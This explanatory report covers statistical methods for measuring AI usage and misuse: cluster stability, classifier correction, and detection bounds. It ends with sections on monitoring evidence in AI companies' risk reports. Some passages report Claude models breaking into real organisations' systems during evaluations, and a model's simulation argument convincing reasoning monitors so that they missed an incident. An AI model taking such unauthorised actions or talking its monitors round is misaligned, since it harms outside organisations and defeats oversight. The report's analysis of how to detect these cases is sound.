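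Where that isn't possible, the analyst can compare similar requests, and clusters help with this even if they aren't natural groups. Anthropic found that people who had signed up at least six months earlier had successful conversations about 5 percentage points more often than newer users. Within the same occupational task and request cluster, the gap was about 3 points. When the analysis also adjusted for the model, the country and the type of use, the gap was about 4 points. Requests within a cluster still vary, so some of the remaining gap may arise because experienced users make easier requests. Claude also judged which conversations had succeeded.

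Two groups can be sorted into the same categories and still not be comparable. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) sorted Australian conversations from WildChat, a dataset collected through a free research chatbot, into OpenAI's categories and compared them with OpenAI's worldwide figures. Writing made up 38% of work-related use in WildChat and 40% in OpenAI's data. But self-expression, which includes role-play and small talk, made up 41% of non-work use in WildChat and 11% in OpenAI's data. This gap may come from the choice of chatbot rather than from nationality, because people who use a free research chatbot probably differ from ChatGPT's ordinary customers.

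### Four ways to grow from 6% to 9%

Comparing periods is also difficult because the analysis itself can change between them. Suppose a company clusters 100,000 conversations in April and another 100,000 in May, and people use the system in exactly the same way in both months. Each set includes 6,000 staff announcements, which lie at 0 on a line, and 11,000 ordinary workplace emails, which lie at 10. Another 3,000 conversations mix the two, such as the baker's email about changed shifts, and lie at 5. The remaining 80,000 are far away.

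In April, k-means groups the mixed conversations with the emails. The two cluster centres are then at 0 and 8.9, and the border halfway between them is at about 4.5, so the mixed conversations stay with the emails. In May, k-means starts from different centres and groups the mixed conversations with the announcements. The centres are then at 1.7 and 10 and the border is at 5.8, so again no conversation changes cluster and the algorithm stops.

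The measured share of staff announcements rose from 6% to 9% of use only because the border between clusters moved. An ordinary significance test would make the rise look real, because it is about 25 times its standard error. The test allows for chance in which conversations the company sampled, but not for a change in how they were divided into clusters.

A new summarising model can have the same effect. Say the company keeps April's centres, so the border stays at 4.5, but the new model's summaries put more emphasis on who will receive a message. If this shifts the mixed conversations from 5 to 4, they cross the border, and the category again rises to 9%.

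The mix of users can also change. If small businesses devote 14% of their conversations to staff announcements and everyone else devotes 4%, announcements make up 6% of all conversations when small businesses account for a fifth of traffic and 9% when they account for half. The share really does rise, even though nobody has changed their habits. Behaviour has changed only in the fourth case, where the same kinds of users make more announcements than before.

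A company can tell these cases apart fairly cheaply:

- To check for a moved border, it can assign April's conversations to May's centres. In the example, April's share would then be 9% too.
- To check for an effect of the summariser, it can have the new model summarise a sample of April's conversations.
- To check for a change in users, it can weight each kind of user in May by its share of traffic in April.

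The first check also works for a cluster that first appears in May. If just as many of April's conversations belong in it, the behaviour was already present in April.

### Refitting, frozen centres and fixed categories

There are three main ways to follow use over time, and each protects against different errors.

| Method | What stays the same | What can still create a false change | What happens to a new behaviour |
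|---|---|---|---|
| Refit the clusters each month | Only the procedure | Moved borders, a new summariser | It can form its own cluster |
| Freeze the centres | The borders | A new summariser or embedding model | It joins the nearest old cluster |
| Use fixed categories | The written definitions | A new classifier | It goes into an old category or "other" |

None of them corrects for a change in users.

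The simplest way to stop cluster borders from moving is to freeze the centres. The company saves April's centres and assigns each later conversation to the nearest one. If people then start asking for help imitating a relative's voice, those requests might be added to a cluster named "Edit audio recordings", which would grow but keep its name. One way to detect such a change is to measure how far April's conversations are from their nearest centres and record the distance that 99% of them fall within. If 3% of June's conversations lie beyond that distance, up from 1% in April, many of them no longer fit the old clusters and someone should check what they are about.

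A compromise is to cluster both months together and count each month's share of every cluster. Both months are then divided by the same cluster borders, and a new behaviour can still get its own centre. But adding another month changes all the earlier figures.

Fixed categories have definitions that people can read and apply to any period. But classifiers make mistakes, and these matter more for trends when the classifier changes. If a category makes up 5% of use, a classifier that catches 80% of it and wrongly adds 2% of everything else would report 5.9%. An updated version that still catches 80% but wrongly adds 5% of the rest would report 8.8%, even if use hadn't changed. Keeping the old classifier avoids this, as does relabelling the old conversations with the new one.

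Even a classifier that never changes can be too inaccurate for some categories. The four-country study *How People Use ChatGPT* used OpenAI's distinction between asking, doing and expressing. The classifier agreed with the reference labels at a kappa of 0.55, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, and only 35% of the conversations it labelled "expressing" belonged in that category. A small measured rise in expressing could easily be a rise in other conversations that the classifier mislabels as expressing.

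The same study shows when to use fixed categories and when to use clusters. It used a fixed list of 24 categories to compare its conversations with OpenAI's published figures, and clusters to see which topics came up within each country. Because it clustered each country separately, a cluster in India and one with a similar name in Brazil may cover different kinds of conversations, so their sizes can't be compared directly.

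### What the companies' own studies show

Anthropic's Economic Index tracks trends mainly with fixed categories. The March edition compared November 2025 with a week in February 2026. On Claude.ai, coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations and personal use rose from 35% to 42%. The combined share of the ten most common occupational tasks fell from 24% to 19%.

The list of tasks stayed the same, so a moved border between clusters can't explain these changes, but several other things can. Anthropic says that students in some countries were on their winter break in February, and that many casual users signed up around that time. Coding work was also moving from Claude.ai to Claude Code, which reaches the models through a separate interface for software. Claude Code splits a job into many small calls, and the classifier can label each as a different task, so the move changed what was being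 counted.

In the June edition, Anthropic reports that personal use made up about 35% of conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. Two samples that differed only in the day of the week could therefore show a shift of almost 15 points, twice the change between November and February. Comparing whole months of continuous samples largely removes this problem. The hourly charts use the same request clusters throughout the day, so the evening peak in recipe requests can't come from a change in cluster boundaries.

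OpenAI has tracked ChatGPT use with fixed categories from the start. Its researchers and their co-authors published the original study, *How People Use ChatGPT*, in September 2025. The company now updates the figures regularly, most recently in October with *Signals individual data* (2026).

According to the documentation for the first release, OpenAI samples 100,000 messages a month and weights them so that each day counts in proportion to its traffic. A model reads the last message, with its context, and assigns it to one of 24 narrow topics, which OpenAI combines into seven broad ones. The prompts are the same as in the original study. This makes the series much easier to compare over time than if the messages were clustered anew each month, although the same prompt can produce different labels if the model changes.

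Sampling error in the worldwide totals is small because the sample is so large. OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* reports that multimedia, the fastest-growing category, makes up 7.8% of messages, and the sampling error on that figure is less than 0.2 percentage points either way. Figures for a single US state are based on far fewer messages, so their sampling error is larger.

Trends are hard to explain. Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) reported that work-related messages fell steadily as a share of the total from July 2024 to December 2025. People may have been turning to ChatGPT more for their private lives, but the mix of users was also changing, with people over 35 sending a growing share of messages in nearly every country. The data also covers only individual accounts, not company accounts or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. If an employee who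 used to paste code into a personal account moves to Codex, the work-related share falls even though that person does as much work with AI as before.

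## How to word and check a conclusion drawn from clusters

A company's evidence should fit the claim it plans to publish. Rerunning a clustering twenty times helps to check how common a behaviour is, or whether it has become more common, but does almost nothing to show that the behaviour occurs at all.

### Existence claims need confirmed cases

A claim that something exists, such as the one about the search-engine spam network, depends on what reviewers find in the accounts. Suppose a cluster of requests for fake invoices appears with only one of twenty random seeds, and reviewers find twelve accounts in it sending the same long prompt within seconds of each other. The company should report "at least twelve accounts", because the cluster may have missed others.

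Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, mostly follows this pattern. Anthropic writes that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and describes each one separately. In one case, investigators traced a suspected Russian espionage operation to more than 20 target organisations. Microsoft had independently published a report in July on the method the group used to deliver malware through hotel wifi, and this evidence from outside Anthropic's own data supports the claim better than any clustering score could.

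### Correcting a measured share

To estimate how common a type of conversation is, the analyst can read the cluster, write a definition from it, and have a classifier apply that definition to a random sample of all conversations.

The classifier will make mistakes, but the analyst can correct for them. Let s be its sensitivity, the share of real cases that it flags, and f its false-positive rate, the share of other conversations that it flags. If the true share is p, the classifier flags

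$$q=sp+f(1-p)$$

of all conversations. Solving for p gives

$$p=\frac{q-f}{s-f}$$

The classifier in the previous section correctly identified 80% of a category and wrongly added 2% of everything else, so it estimated the category's share at 5.9% when the true share was 5%. The formula recovers the true share: (0.059 − 0.02)/(0.80 − 0.02) = 0.05.

This correction is only as accurate as the analyst's estimates of s and f. Suppose the 2% false-positive rate comes from 500 hand-checked conversations outside the category, ten of which the classifier flagged. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.0% to 3.7%, so the corrected share could be from about 3% to 6%. Running the classifier on another million conversations wouldn't narrow that range.

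Prediction-powered inference avoids borrowing error rates from another dataset. The classifier labels all N conversations in the sample, people label a random n of them, and the analyst uses the second set to correct the first. With gᵢ for the classifier's label and yⱼ for the human one (1 for yes, 0 for no), the estimate is

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}g_i+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(y_j-g_j)$$

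Suppose the classifier flags 5.9% of a million conversations, and people label 2,000 of the million and find that it missed 20 real cases and wrongly flagged 38 others. The correction is (20 − 38)/2,000, or −0.9 percentage points, so the estimate is 5.0%, with a 95% interval from about 4.3% to 5.7%. The human labels alone would give an interval from 4.0% to 6.0%, and people would have to label about 3,300 conversations to match the narrower interval without the classifier.

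A poor classifier doesn't bias this estimate, but it can make the interval wider than it would be using the human labels alone. Some versions of the method therefore give the classifier less weight when it is often wrong. All versions assume the human labels are right, which is doubtful for a category such as "concerning".

### What finding nothing rules out

If reviewers check one million independently sampled conversations and find no case of a behaviour, the upper 95% bound on its true share of conversations is about 3 per million. If the true share is p, the chance of finding no case in n conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n.

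This assumes that the reviewers would recognise every case. If they detect only a share s of the cases, the bound becomes

$$p_{\max}\approx\frac{3}{ns}$$

At a sensitivity of 20%, the upper limit on the rate is 15 cases per million conversations. A service with 100 million conversations a month could then rule out only monthly totals above 1,500 cases, compared with totals above 300 if sensitivity were perfect.

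The earlier campaign of 500 chats in 100 million, or 5 per million, falls between the two. The chance of detecting none of its chats in a random sample of one million is less than 1% with perfect detection and 37% at 20% sensitivity.

The sensitivity has to cover the whole process, from the summary to the analyst who reads the cluster names. A company can measure it by planting known cases. If analysts report 10 out of 50 planted conversations, the estimate is 20%, but the true figure could plausibly be as low as 10%, which would make the cautious bound 30 per million. If a campaign is too small to affect any cluster's name, the sensitivity may be close to zero, and finding no cluster about it is then almost no evidence that the campaign is absent.

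Planted cases also have to resemble real ones. Anthropic tested a classifier for nuclear conversations on synthetic exchanges, and it caught almost 95% of the concerning ones without flagging any harmless ones. Someone who knows about the classifier would probably word their messages differently than the synthetic exchanges do. In a report on its safeguards, Anthropic expects their effectiveness to change as attackers and defenders adapt, so a detection rate measured last year may no longer hold.

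The bound also depends on how many of the draws are independent. If the company picks 20,000 accounts at random and checks all of their conversations, it may read a million conversations, but it has only 20,000 independent draws. If it finds no offending account, the bound is 3 in 20,000, or 150 per million accounts.

The bound also doesn't cover traffic outside the sample. Tamkin and colleagues excluded business customers from their 2024 usage results, and some customers don't let Anthropic retain their conversations. In November, *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reported on a tool that helps these customers find misuse spread over many requests while their data stays in their own cloud.

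### Two real searches

Anthropic's search for security incidents in its own tests shows how an incomplete sample can mislead. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* described three cases, found by searching about 141,000 transcripts, in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. In August the company noticed that the search had left out some transcripts from tests with internet access, and these contained a fourth incident. The statement that Anthropic had found three incidents was still true, but it would have been wrong to conclude from it that there were only three.

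Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, selected 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. The search found the four known incidents again and "no other cases of similar or worse severity". Finding known cases again is a useful test of sensitivity, but four cases are too few to estimate it precisely. A search that caught only 47% of such incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time. All four also came from tests built by the same outside partner, so they provide little evidence of how well the search would detect other kinds of incidents.

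The main difficulty in the second search was sensitivity. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes eleven months in which Anthropic's blocking classifiers for biological weapons did not run on its human-feedback platforms. About 50,000 people had access. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check every human turn, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate red-teaming, in which people test a model by trying to get harmful answers. Staff read the other 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

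Claude checked every exchange, so the first step had no sampling error. But Claude could have missed something, and the article gives no detection rate. Assuming its misses were independent, if Claude caught half of all concerning transcripts, finding none would make it unlikely that there were more than four. If it caught only 20%, finding none would make it unlikely that there were more than 13. A result of zero is therefore good evidence against widespread misuse, but much weaker evidence against a single serious attempt, which is the greater worry with biological weapons.

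The red-teaming transcripts leave more uncertainty. Finding nothing concerning in 30 of the 378 is compatible with up to about 34 concerning transcripts in the full set. According to The Next Web, Anthropic acknowledged that an attacker could probably have got a red-teaming job at one of its vendors, so a careful attacker's transcripts might be in this set. Reading the remaining 348 would have taken staff a few days at most.

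### Claude's assessments of its own conversations

A company can check its clusters against a method that doesn't use clustering. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Anthropic has used since June. After each of Claude's replies, the system adds a short instruction asking Claude to assess the conversation. The assessment includes whether the request may be harmful, the kind of harm, how urgently a person should review it, whether Claude refused, and a one-sentence reason. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation.

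Self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. This is accurate enough to be useful, but most flags could still be wrong if harmful conversations are rare. For example, if one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, there would be 780 correct flags and about 10,000 false ones per million conversations, so only about 7% of flags would be correct.

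Combining flags by account helps reduce false positives. If the errors are independent, an innocent user with 20 conversations in a day has about a 0.1% chance of getting three or more flags. But the errors often won't be independent, since a security researcher may ask 20 innocent questions that all look suspicious.

An article from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng), *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！* (2026), reports that Anthropic groups the flags by organisation every night and sends accounts with several serious flags to its safety team. In one investigation, this method exposed a single business customer with more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse, which Anthropic reported to the US centre for missing and exploited children. That discovery doesn't depend on the 78% figure.

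According to the same article, the 78% isn't an independent measure of accuracy. Another Claude model, Mythos Preview, wrote the example assessments used to train the system, and later training rewarded the system for setting priorities close to Mythos Preview's. If a closely related model also supplies the benchmark, the score partly measures how well the system learned to match Mythos Preview.

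Suppose, for example, that 1,000 conversations are harmful and the stronger classifier flags 500 of them. Self-assessment flags 390 of those 500, or 78%. If the two systems made unrelated mistakes, self-assessment would also catch about 78% of the other 500. But if the stronger classifier missed those conversations because they were disguised in a way that both systems tend to miss, self-assessment might catch only 50 of them. Its real sensitivity would then be 440 out of 1,000, or 44%, but the published figure would still be 78%. To tell the two cases apart, people would need to label a random sample of conversations, including some that neither system flagged.

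O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, also warns that a prompt that persuades Claude to help with something harmful may lead it to judge the conversation harmless. Anthropic saw something similar when it tested new monitors on the incidents described above. The monitors that read a model's reasoning missed the incident involving Claude Mythos 5 because the model's argument that it was in a simulation convinced them.

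Some evidence also supports the method. According to Ifeng, Anthropic removed examples of cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data, and the system still caught these almost as often. The method has also found large-scale misuse that other methods missed. A cluster that looks suspicious and has many self-assessment flags is worth reviewing early. But if Claude wrote the summaries, named the cluster and assessed the conversations, their agreement is closer to one piece of evidence than to three. User complaints, payment records, outside tips and human readers are better corroboration because they can be wrong in different ways.

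### From a cluster to a published sentence

In an invented example, a company clusters a random sample of one million conversations from October and finds 2,400 in a cluster named "Write landlord references for rental applications". In April, a separate run on another million had produced a cluster with the same name and 1,200 conversations. Several summaries describe references that no landlord wrote, so an analyst drafts the headline "Rental fraud has doubled since April".

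Before doing any checks, the team writes down that it will count any conversation where the user asks for a landlord's reference that the landlord neither wrote nor approved. This stops anyone from choosing the most striking definition afterwards.

The team then clusters both months together repeatedly, changing one choice at a time. After each run, it adds up all the clusters that appear to fit the definition and recalculates the two numbers.

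| What the team changes | Share in October | October compared with April |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.24% | 1.4 times |
| The seed (20 runs) | 0.19% to 0.27% | 1.2 to 1.6 times |
| The sample (two halves, split by account) | 0.22% to 0.25% | 1.3 to 1.5 times |
| k (halved and doubled) | 0.13% to 0.41% | 1.2 to 1.5 times |
| The embedding model (two others) | 0.17% to 0.30% | 1.1 to 1.5 times |
| The summarising model and its prompt | 0.20% to 0.33% | 1.1 to 1.3 times |

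The topic grew in every run but never doubled, and its share varied threefold. These ranges are much more informative than an average adjusted Rand index for the whole partition, which depends almost entirely on the other 99.8% of conversations and could be high even if this cluster disappeared. The choices can also interact, so the team should try a few random combinations.

As a null model, the team splits April's conversations into two random halves and clusters each separately. The halves differ only by chance, yet 8% of clusters of this size have a cluster with the same name in the other half that is at least twice as large. The method could therefore easily have produced the original doubling without any change in use.

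Next, authorised reviewers read 100 random conversations from the cluster and the 100 nearest ones outside it. Only 62 of those from the cluster meet the definition. Most of the other 38 come from landlords drafting genuine references. Nine of the conversations outside the cluster also meet the definition, so the cluster misses some cases.

Finally, the team draws a new random sample of a million conversations from November and runs a classifier based on the written definition instead of clustering them. The classifier flags 2,500 conversations. Reviewers read 500 of these and confirm 350, which implies about 1,750 real cases among those flagged. They also read 5,000 random unflagged conversations and find one real case. That suggests about 200 missed cases in the full sample, but the number could be from 5 to 1,100. The best estimate of the share of real cases is about 0.2%, with a plausible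 range of 0.17% to 0.30%. The upper end is far from the estimate mainly because missed cases are hard to count.

The same classifier flags 2,000 conversations in April's sample, and reviewers again confirm 70% of those they read. Confirmed requests have therefore risen by about a quarter, assuming the classifier misses a similar share in both months.

| Claim | Too weak to be useful | Fair | Overstated |
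|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | "Some activity may relate to rental documents." | "Reviewers confirmed that some users asked for references that no landlord had approved." | "We uncovered a rental-fraud network." |
| Prevalence | "A small number of users do this." | "About 0.2% of sampled November conversations met our definition (plausible range 0.17% to 0.30%)." | "0.24% of our users commit rental fraud." |
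| Change | "Patterns of use may be shifting." | "Detected requests rose by about a quarter from April to November. We don't know whether the mix of users changed." | "Rental fraud has doubled since April." |
| Absence of forged childcare references | "We are not aware of any." | "We found none in a random million. Our test detected 20% of planted cases, so the rate could be as high as 15 per million." | "Nobody uses our system to forge childcare references." |

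The overstated prevalence claim also counts conversations as users and requests as crimes. Rerunning the clustering can't reveal this kind of mistake, which may be the most common one in headlines.

### Cost and urgency

The computing is cheap. At the rates in Clio's 2024 cost estimate, summarising the two million conversations costs about $900, and each full rerun of the later stages costs about $76. The 26 runs that reuse the summaries would cost about $2,000 in total, and summarising everything again with another prompt would add roughly $1,000.

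Human reading takes more work. The example requires people to read about 6,200 conversations, which takes around 100 hours at a minute each. It also gives up some of the privacy that clustering is meant to protect. A company could reasonably use the full procedure only for its main findings and publish the rest as examples of use, without percentages.

A safety team may be unable to wait for 26 reruns while someone is using its model to defraud people, which is a good reason not to require a cluster to be stable before investigating it. If only one suspicious cluster in twenty is a real operation, and each takes two hours to check, the team finds one for every 40 hours of work. But if it automatically banned the accounts in all twenty clusters, it would be wrong about nineteen of them.

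Content moderators already use different thresholds for different actions. TSPA, a professional association for trust and safety staff, gives the example of a system that automatically removes posts a model scores above 0.99 and sends those between 0.8 and 0.99 to a person for review. A weak signal from clusters should be enough for someone to investigate, and a temporary limit on an account may be justified while they do, but a ban needs evidence about that account. Publishing a percentage can nearly always wait until the clustering has been rerun.

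Anthropic's July disclosure shows that, when publishing quickly, it is safer to report what happened than what a model believed. Anthropic was right that the three incidents had happened. But it had also written that Claude appeared to attack real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. In September, Anthropic said it should have avoided such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said.

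### Monitoring evidence in risk reports and rules

Companies also use monitoring to argue that their models are safe enough to deploy. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) grades its claims in words. For example, it calls unknown severe misalignment that broadly affects a model's behaviour "very unlikely", and says that catastrophic harm from several other kinds is "likely to be mitigated". It also describes how Anthropic evaluated its automated monitoring and what the monitoring's limitations are. This is better than a bare assurance, but readers can't calculate a bound on the risk from "very unlikely". To do that, they would need to know what share of activity the monitors cover and what share of planted misbehaviour the monitors catch.

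Anthropic argued that its claims supported an overall rating of "very low" for the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings, but it chose "low" because it had become less certain. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, agreed with the more cautious rating but doubted one of the arguments behind it, that monitoring would reveal a badly misbehaving model. Anthropic noticed the July incidents only after a disclosure by OpenAI prompted it to search.

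The February report shows why any such rating should come with a description of what was monitored. Anthropic had rated the risk from biological and chemical weapons "very low" without considering its human feedback platforms, where the classifiers were off. More accurate classifiers could not have prevented this error. Anthropic has since corrected the rating to "low", and said the discovery implied "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

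The period a review covers also matters. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that Anthropic reviewed the model for 24 hours before wider internal use, and that the most concerning behaviour emerged only later, during monitored use. An honest report of that review would have said that it found nothing in 24 hours. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assesses agents inside four AI companies, gives its dates, February 16 to March 16, at the top.

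The September threat report is less informative on this point. Anthropic writes that it found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models, and mentions the safeguards on them. This finding is equally consistent with attackers staying away, safeguards stopping them or investigators missing them. The number of conversations searched and a measured detection rate would help readers choose between these explanations.

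Outside review doesn't always fill such gaps. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that they worked only from the report and that Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it redacted nothing. They could assess the report's reasoning but not rerun a monitor or read a sample of transcripts. Anthropic has since given METR much wider access to investigate the four incidents.

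Anthropic wrote some of the rules behind these documents itself. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, it publishes a risk report every three to six months. On its page about voluntary commitments, Anthropic says it updates its detection methods in response to how people use its models. The page also lists channels for outsiders to report problems. Readers can't learn from the schedule or the channels how much misuse the detection methods miss.

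Any rule that requires companies to report only the incidents they know about has the same limit. The reports can show that incidents happened, but not how many. A company with poor monitoring will have fewer incidents to report than one with good monitoring, so regulators who compared the totals could easily reward poor monitoring.

In a follow-up letter about the July incidents, the office of US Representative Casar asked Anthropic what period, models and types of evaluation the 141,006 reviewed runs covered, and whether the company could affirm that the three incidents were the only ones. The first question is better because a company can answer it exactly, while no search can justify a plain yes to the second. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October about a different set of milder cases, uses the more defensible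 phrase "we've identified to date". A reporting rule could require that phrase to come with the number of transcripts searched, what the search left out, and how many planted cases it found.
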